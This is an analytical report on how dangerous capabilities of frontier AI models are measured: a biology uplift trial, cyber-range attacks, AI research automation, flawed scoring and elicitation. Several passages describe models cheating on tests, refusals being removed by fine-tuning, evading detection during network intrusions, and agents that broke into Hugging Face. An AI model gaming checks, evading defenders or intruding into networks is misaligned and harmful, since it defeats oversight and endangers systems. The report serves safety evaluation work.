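The trial's result may not hold for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. But SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has an interest in showing that written skill matters. Better advice also doesn't guarantee that novices will follow it successfully. The low pass rate on *BenchBench-Cloning* is another reason for caution, although its tasks require a complete plan, whereas choosing DNA pieces in the trial was a much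 narrower problem.

Only another trial could settle this, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. After learning the 2025 result, forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a repeat trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Most had overestimated the models the first time, and they may have overcorrected.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

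Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as the feel for handling a delicate sample. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the need for such skill limits what AI can add. Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out through repeated failure under an experienced mentor. Even moving liquid accurately from one container to another can take a student more than 50 attempts. If execution is the hard part, a model that makes information easier to find removes a fairly small obstacle.

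Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, or in days with it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only foundational skills. They cite the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year as evidence that ordinary people can acquire these skills. But students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success doesn't show that someone could learn the skills alone.

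The trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results partly support each side. Experts had expected the cell task to be difficult for novices because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group completed it. Five people in that group completed all three core tasks without a model or any training beyond safety, so tacit knowledge wasn't an absolute barrier. But more than 90% of participants didn't complete the core tasks, and 17 of the 29 people who had the right DNA and method still failed.

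Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This suggests that some knowledge that is hard to convey in text is easy to convey by demonstration, which weakens the argument that only a mentor can teach it. It also suggests that models could become more useful if they can watch a novice work and correct mistakes.

Automation might make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment that runs them. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and the study didn't test whether novices could use the laboratory for dangerous work.

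### Materials, motive and trained attackers

Participants in the trial worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and they did the tasks separately rather than as a single project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether someone could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process alone.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Testers can't safely carry out this whole process. They can ask people to write acquisition plans, as Anthropic has, but a plan that a grader rates highly might still fail when a supplier checks who is buying.

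Motive is even harder to test. The participants were volunteers who received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. Someone who wanted to cause harm might be more persistent, or might give up sooner without the structure of a daily session. Guerra also raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm, which a trial can't detect if it assigns everyone the same harmless goal.

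The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. They could spot some of the errors that misled the novices and ask better questions, so a model might help them more. In the planning trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs did much better with AI, but no comparable laboratory result shows whether such an advantage carries over to laboratory work.

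One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the work is new. Finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. The novice trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, but it cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for one well-known set of written biology questions.

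## Cyber and AI research: test tasks compared with real work

Hacking and AI research happen almost entirely on computers, so testers can come much closer to the real activity than they can in biology, where they have to stop well short of making a real weapon. They can let a model attack an imitation company network, or give it a research question whose answer nobody has published. The remaining differences between test and reality can raise or lower a score.

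### What capture-the-flag challenges leave out

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to grade because a program only has to check whether the model submitted the right hidden text. AISI uses 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lowest level is for people with some technical skill but little security knowledge, such as data analysts, and the highest is for experts.

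*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why AISI wanted more realistic tests. Most challenges test skills on Linux servers, although many company networks run on Windows. A typical challenge has a few machines that can all reach one another, so a quick scan shows the whole layout. A real intruder has to explore, follow leads that go nowhere, and use what they learn in one part of the network to get into another. Competition designers leave this work out because players would find it boring, but attackers may need the most help with it.

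Few challenges include good monitoring, so models are rarely penalized for activity that is easy to detect. Challenges also usually end when the model finds the hidden text, whereas someone stealing data would still have to get it out undetected.

Players also post their solutions to public challenges online, so a model may have been trained on them. AISI commissions its own challenges, partly to match them to its threat models. But it then has to recruit people to establish a human baseline, which hundreds of competitors had already provided for the public challenges.

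Cyber ranges address some of these weaknesses, because testers can include Windows, firewalls and false leads. Ghanem says that the attacker in AISI's ranges starts with a foothold in the network, so the ranges don't test whether a model could get in from outside.

### Results on The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

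In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the earlier version's 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for the newer version's 6, so the improvement on this range could be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

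Cooling Tower imitates a site with industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems. If a model has to complete the steps in order, a failure at one step leaves its ability at later ones untested. An attacker who could get past the office network without help might still get useful help from the model with the rest. Testers could check this by starting some attempts at later steps.

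AISI also says its ranges were easier than real targets because they had no active defenders, lacked security tools that companies often use, and didn't penalize models for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The models also had some help in judging their own work, because the software in AISI's cyber tests told them whether they had completed the task (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

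A made-up example shows how much detection could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that leads defenders to shut the attack down. The chance of getting through all the steps undetected is 0.95³², or about 19%, so a model that would finish 60% of the time without defenders would finish about 12% of the time with them. This assumes the model doesn't adapt, but a model that knew about the alarms might choose quieter methods.

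Detection also affects how testers should count repeated attempts. AISI reports the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI counts one of its internal ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts works, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% on average by AISI's method but have an 81% chance of passing by OpenAI's. AISI's method is the better guide if an attacker's first failure would alert the defenders, and OpenAI's is better if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

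### How well short tasks predicted the range results

Mythos Preview's results on AISI's easier tasks gave almost no indication that it would do so much better than other models on The Last Ones, a cyber range. It solved more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, a result UC Today describes as broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Neither of those models finished the range.

The expert-level tasks were more informative. Digital Watch gives pass rates of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The first two models completed The Last Ones in some attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. But three models are too few to establish a reliable relationship, and the measurements vary. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April, and its count of GPT-5.5's complete runs of The Last Ones went from 2 in 10 to 3.

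Testers can't forecast performance on a range by multiplying success rates on short tasks. If Mythos Preview had a 73% chance of completing each of the 32 steps and could never retry, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. It actually finished three times in ten, so a developer who relied on the multiplication would have greatly underestimated the danger. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert-level task, and a model that fails at one can go back and try something else.

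A small improvement on short tasks can double a model's chance of finishing a long one. If all 32 steps in the range were equally hard and independent, a model would need to complete each step 96.3% of the time to finish the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish in 6 of 10. To have a good chance of detecting that difference with short tasks, testers would need roughly 900 attempts with each version of the model.

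By May, the short tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models. Only six of those AISI used to track progress would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models still failed many of their attempts at The Last Ones, so these results don't show that they can carry out long attacks reliably. The steps of a range depend on one another, and a model can lose track of what it has learned or use up its text limit on a false lead.

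Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the same problem had affected public debate. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests then available. Newer, harder tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) showed a clear gap between the two. Some early comparisons had also used the first version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the later version but had the same name.

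### Defended networks and real software

AISI responded to the limits of its first ranges by spending five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later solved in every completed run. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. AISI had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, but its experience with earlier models and ranges had led it to underestimate the danger.

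Zero Energy leaves out both obstacles and opportunities. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to attacks. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, was off because it didn't work well with the software running the simulation. The setup error that started the models too far inside the network removed another obstacle. These omissions make Zero Energy easier to attack than a company with the same network and a good security team.

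Other omissions make an attack harder. The network had no real users for a model to deceive, no cloud login services, and none of the old systems that companies forget to update. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the internet was off, so the models couldn't look anything up or download a tool. No human steered them either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' technical ability, since more computing power or better supporting software could have improved their results, but it is less clearly true of their chance of success against a defended company.

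Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

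Failing Zero Energy is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because a real target can be easier to break into than a range that experts have spent months securing. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The comparison isn't exact, because hundreds of agents took part in that attack and some may have been running the other model.

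Testing on real software avoids some of these problems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports the model's results on three kinds of task. The model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at multi-step scenarios. In the third kind of task, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, called "elite".

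A developer who looked only at the short challenges would overestimate how often the model succeeds at the rest, especially because one success in several attempts was enough to count. In the last set of scores, the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. These differences may be due to chance. If they aren't, the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what models find difficult, and testing the easiest threats first would be less reassuring than it seems.

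Results on real software depend on how many flaws are left to find. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Epoch AI reports that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. By contrast, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine UK government organisations spent a month using leading models to search their own public code. They recorded 407 findings, some of them critical, and spent £13,000 on the models. A developer who tested Mythos Preview only on curl could conclude that it was weak, when curl may have had few flaws left to find.

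The government teams had specialists to direct the models and check their findings, and some of the weaknesses were already known. Their results therefore measure what skilled people can do with a model. The teams also found that many models were about equally good at scanning code once people had divided the work into small, well-defined tasks. If attackers divide the work this way, a model with a mediocre score on an unaided test could be nearly as useful to them as the best one.

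### AI research

Developers test whether models can automate AI research because a model that sped it up could lead to other dangerous abilities sooner. Much of this research is writing and running code, which is easy to test. The rest includes choosing a worthwhile question, deciding which experiments would answer it, and noticing when a result is wrong.

Anthropic reported that a model achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a task that involved making AI training code run faster. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. The two findings are compatible, because the overall gain depends on how much of the work the model accelerates. If a share *f* of research time goes on work that becomes *s* times as fast, research as a whole becomes

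1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

times as fast. Suppose that 10% of research time goes on tasks like the one in the test. Making them 52 times as fast would speed up research as a whole by only about 11%. To double the pace, researchers would have to spend about 51% of their time on tasks that the model accelerated this much.

The 52-fold figure may also be larger than the gain available on real training code. A company's engineers have usually spent a long time optimizing such code, so a model has less waste to remove. But faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers, a benefit not included in the formula.

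Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished questions from research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

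A strength of this study is that it used unpublished questions, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. Its main weakness is that it covers only two cases. The original researchers were also judging an alternative to their own work, which may have made them stricter than an outside reviewer. Even so, a test that checked only whether the agents' code ran would have rated their work much more favourably than the researchers did.

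A rejected paper is also weak evidence for an inability argument. The agents were weak at producing research that experts would accept, but a company with its own experts doesn't need a model to do that alone. If the model does the engineering and people supply the judgement, research can speed up even though the model would fail every test of independent work.

OpenAI's results on its own research tasks raise the same difficulty. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Testers who count these assisted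 tasks as successes exaggerate what the model can do alone, but counting them as failures leaves out the time the model saves the people who stepped in.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's scores on real research tasks were flat, even though the company's models had improved on many other tests. If Naam is right, gains on ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to gains in research. But a flat score doesn't show why progress has stopped. The remaining tasks might require judgement that the models lack, or the tasks might contain mistakes that make them impossible to pass.

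### When the scoring is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair real software, and developers long used it to measure coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6% on the whole set.

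The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. The two faults don't reliably cancel out, because a model that had memorised many answers could look better than it was, while one that solved the problems in an original way could look worse. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It audited only problems that models kept failing, so the share of flawed tests in the full set is probably lower than 59.4%.

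Some cyber tests have similar faults. In ExploitGym, models must exploit 898 flaws to run any code they like on the target. Its designers told Epoch AI that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 50% has exploited about 77% of the flaws that can be exploited this way. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program by using one particular flaw, but Epoch AI thinks the instructions don't make this clear enough. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some kind of crash more than 95% of the time, so a model can lose marks for finding a different flaw that might be just as useful to an attacker.

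Cheating is a harder problem because testers may not be able to tell what the model would have achieved without it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task. It cheats in 8, and without cheating it succeeds in 8 and fails in 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 67%, but that could also mislead, because models may cheat most often on the tasks they find hardest. To find out what the model can do, testers would have to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the task again.

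Even with perfect scoring, METR's figures become unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. METR has to extend a fitted curve into a range where it has almost no data, so the result depends on the curve's slope there. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on 16-hour tasks, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds fall by a quarter each time the task length doubles, the model's time horizon is about 43 hours. If they fall by a tenth, it is about 230 hours.

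Cheating on a test is also evidence of an ability relevant to harm by a model acting on its own. A model that can find and exploit a fault in the scoring software may be able to get round other controls. Evaluators who only mark the attempt as a failure would discard that evidence.

### Which errors matter for a low score

A developer can sort these faults by their effect on the apparent danger:

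| | Hides danger | Exaggerates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ranges | No users to deceive or neglected systems to exploit; later steps untested after an early failure | No active defenders; a start inside the network |
| AI research tasks | No credit for work that needs some human help | Tasks with unusually clear goals; credit for work that people rescued |
| Scoring | Correct solutions rejected; cheating counted as failure | Answers leaked in training; cheating counted as success |

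The faults in the middle column are the dangerous ones for an inability argument. Those in the right-hand column matter mainly when a developer uses an inflated score as the standard for judging later models safe.

A developer also cannot assume that faults in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 40% on 100 tasks. If 20 of those tasks reject every correct solution, the model has passed 40 of the 80 working tasks, so its corrected score is 50% and reaches the threshold. Those 80 tasks may have been too easy because they had no defenders, but the developer would have to measure that effect before using it to discount the corrected score. To find the faulty tasks, the developer can start by reading the failed attempts, as OpenAI did with the SWE-bench problems, and identifying those that failed because of the test.

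## Capability elicitation: raising a score and deciding when to stop

A model can do badly on a fair, correctly scored test because the testers wrote a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or ended the run too soon. A developer making an inability argument has to show that more elicitation wouldn't have raised the score past the threshold.

Tests that aren't meant to show that a model lacks a capability may need less elicitation. Identical prompts make models easier to compare but may suit one model better than another, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. A poor result with an unsuitable prompt is little evidence of what the model could do with a better one. An inability argument concerns the model's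 best performance, so testers have to adapt their methods to the model. The guide recommends that they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

### From a development set to a final score

Testers try improvements on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final score. In guidelines for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) warns that a much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean the improvements suit only the development tasks. If a new scaffold raises the development score from 40% to 70% but the test score only from 40% to 45%, the testers have probably tuned it to quirks of the development tasks. METR suggests also running a less specialised version on the test set, in case the tuning has lowered the score there.

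AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds some standard experimental practices. Researchers measure a baseline first, so that they can tell which changes help. They run a small pilot and check that no test tasks have leaked into the material they use for elicitation. They also report ideas that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Testers then have to stop the model refusing. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 capture-the-flag challenges, three times each, and counted refusals as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, far below the 94.1% of GPT-5.5, an older model. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused every attempt and scored zero. The paper is about the cost of security work, so it made sense to test the models as customers get them.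 But these scores would be worthless as evidence that a model lacks the ability to do the tasks. METR expects small amounts of fine-tuning to remove refusals.

Once the model is trying, testers can improve the prompt. They might ask it to plan before acting, split the task into parts, or check its answer while it still has time.

Evaluators also choose tools and a scaffold. At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long to fit in the text it can read at once. A more complicated scaffold isn't always better. In a separate study, METR found that two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model.

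Testers can then have several copies of the model criticise one another's work, or generate several answers and pick the best, if they have some way of recognising it. METR's most elaborate agent in that study proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

METR also recommends at least enough fine-tuning for the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, although outside testers often lack the access this requires. If the developer has several versions of the model or the scaffold, testers should use whichever performs best. If a new model is worse than its predecessors at something as basic as following instructions, the elicitation has probably gone wrong.

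### Sorting the failures that remain

After these steps, testers read the failed attempts and ask how easily more work could fix them. METR divides failures into three kinds.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of time left. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or can't use information it read earlier. A trade-off comes from a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step carefully may run out of time on a long task.

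Many failures are hard to classify as spurious or real. METR suggests that a failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks may need only one extra line in its prompt. If a model instead overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, it probably lacks the skill to judge it.

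Testers should correct spurious failures, even on the test set. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. They should try to fix real failures on the development set but not on the test set. They can treat trade-offs as either spurious or real failures.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 test tasks. The testers judge 15 of its failures to be spurious, 10 to be trade-offs and 35 to be real. If they count the spurious failures as successes, the score rises to 55%, and if they count the trade-offs too, it rises to 65%. Whether the model crosses a 50% threshold therefore depends on how the testers classify the 15 failures they judged spurious.

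A developer who wants a low score has an incentive to attribute failures to the limits of the model's ability. METR recommends that someone outside the team read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure has an acceptable explanation. Its warning signs include a score that falls after testers exclude or repeat some runs, a low success rate on easy tasks, and scores that vary wildly when the model repeats one task. Such variation may come from a crash or an ambiguous instruction.

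METR lets testers stop work on the development set once they have dealt with all the spurious failures. They must also have addressed either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. The second option keeps the work manageable, but it allows testers to stop while the score is still rising, in which case their result shows what a moderate effort achieved.

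To cover this gap, METR asks the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team might try 100 ideas and find one that works. METR would like another team to check the declaration later by trying to raise the score.

METR thought that a small, experienced team could follow the guidelines within a month, though reading and repairing failures would take a lot of work. When METR published the guidelines, it hadn't used them for a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

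### Early estimates of the gains

METR's 2024 study, which compared its own scaffolds with public ones, also measured how much post-training improved GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. With a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 produced a gain of about the same size.

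METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and choosing among proposed actions. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that testers must fine-tune a model for basic agent skills before evaluating it, but that further large gains are hard to get after competent fine-tuning.

Both figures may be inaccurate. METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the original GPT-4, so better prompts might have narrowed the 25-point gap. The 8-point gain may be too low because METR couldn't change the model's weights and the tasks weren't dangerous. OpenAI had presumably put more work into ordinary programming than into anything resembling an attack, so there may have been more left to gain on dangerous tasks.

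Researchers sometimes convert such improvements into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a new scaffold performs as well as an unaided model that took five times as much computing power to train, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5. AISI's protocol cites research that put the gain from elicitation techniques at 5 to 20.

A developer can't convert the published range into a margin for its own test without knowing how scores on that test respond to training compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by 10 points, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 adds 10 × log₁₀(5), or about 7 points, and a gain of 20 adds about 13. If the tenfold increase raises the score by 20 points, the same gains add about 14 and 26 points.

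Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how such gains grow over time for models whose weights have been published or stolen, since other people can keep improving those models. They concluded that the data were insufficient. One of the main unknowns was how well improvements combine. Two techniques with gains of 5 each might together give a gain of 25 if they fix different problems, or hardly more than 5 if they fix the same one.

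These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but many models from 2025 and 2026 keep improving far beyond that point.

### What larger token budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured this effect in June 2026. They used three simple methods, with the same general scaffold for every model. First, they greatly increased the token budget for each attempt, which is the limit on how much text the model may read and write. Second, they used context compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work when the running text grows too long. Third, they let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but ended the attempt if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

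McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five with only confirmation that the answer had been saved. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks: a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges and The Last Ones. The study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks in total, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

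The table compares the study's budgets with those that other testers typically use. Where typical budgets vary, it gives the upper end. The last column is the average gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
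| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The two software benchmarks gained less than 2 points, but this is weak evidence that extra tokens don't help with software, because their budgets didn't even double, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam rose 78-fold. Relative to the increase in budget, TerminalBench gained more than Humanity's Last Exam did. That estimate is rough because the increase was so small, but other results from the study also suggest that extra tokens help. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can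 actually do*, success rates on the software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, a gain that testers using the smaller budget would have missed.

The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The study used only 12 of its problems, and the gains varied widely from one model to another.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose by 25.2 points from a model's first answer to its best when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. The larger gain is more relevant to a threat model if the attacker could check the model's work. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack program works, but a novice in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn that a protocol was wrong.

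Even the scores without feedback may be higher than such a novice could achieve, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the model's answers was right, and the novice wouldn't know which one to use. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Measuring whether a score is still rising

If a model's score is still rising when its budget runs out, the test hasn't found the limit of what it can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure growth at the limit by comparing the score at the full budget, or cap, with the score at half of it:

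growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2).

Suppose a model scores 59% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million. Doubling the budget added 3 points, which is equivalent to about 10 points per tenfold increase (3 / log₁₀ 2). If that rate continued, the model would score about 72% with 500 million tokens, and it would reach a threshold of 70% with a little over six times the 50-million-token budget.

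McFadyen and colleagues count growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. By this standard, all ten models that took the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million and three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million.

The standard is easy to meet, because growth of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget is a rise of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag challenges, so two attempts that first succeeded after 25 million tokens would be enough to classify it as still improving. All ten models met the standard, which is good evidence that scores had not generally levelled off by 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that any one model would have improved much with a larger budget. The Decoder gives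 a better idea of the size of the effect, reporting that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens and that the newest models did better still with more than 100 million.

Extrapolating from the last doubling can also make a model look safer than it is. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who counted only complete takeovers at budgets of 10 million and 20 million tokens would have seen no successes and calculated zero growth, just before the model became able to finish. Counting the steps completed, as McFadyen and colleagues did, gives more warning.

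A fixed token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks, where the model is most likely to run out of tokens. A developer that gives a model only enough tokens for short attacks might therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't carry out longer ones. The Decoder reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a cyber time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

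Newer models are often better at using a large budget. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models in AISI's study levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models generally kept rising. A budget that was ample for one generation may be too small for the next, and comparing the two at that budget would understate the progress. For a chart of progress in cyber abilities over time, AISI used a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the limit in its high-budget tests.

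Readers often can't tell whether a low score came from a small token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks, and 42 didn't report a token limit.

### Why a flat curve can mislead

When more tokens stop raising the score, the model hasn't necessarily reached its limit. The plateau also depends on the scaffold, prompts and rules used in the test, and changing any of these might make the score rise again.

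On HealthBench, for example, scores levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens and barely rose with hundreds of times as many. McFadyen and colleagues then divided the same total budget among ten shorter, independent attempts, and counted a success if at least one reached the median score for the whole study. The success rate rose from 50% for a single long attempt to 78% for the ten short ones. The models could produce better answers, but they rarely found them by continuing an attempt that had started badly.

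Only someone who can recognise the best of ten answers can get that gain, and its size depends on the task. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts raised the success rate by less than 3 points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so testers have to try both methods.

The rule for ending repetitive attempts also affected the curves. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had used up its tokens. Raising the token cap further would have changed little for those attempts. A prompt to try a new approach might have helped, or a person who noticed that the model was stuck.

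Context compaction can cause a similar problem. If the model's summary leaves out a password or a failed idea, the model may spend the rest of its token budget finding the password again or retrying the idea. More tokens won't help much until someone improves how the model keeps notes. McFadyen and colleagues used one general scaffold and deliberately simple methods, and they present their results as a lower bound on what models can achieve.

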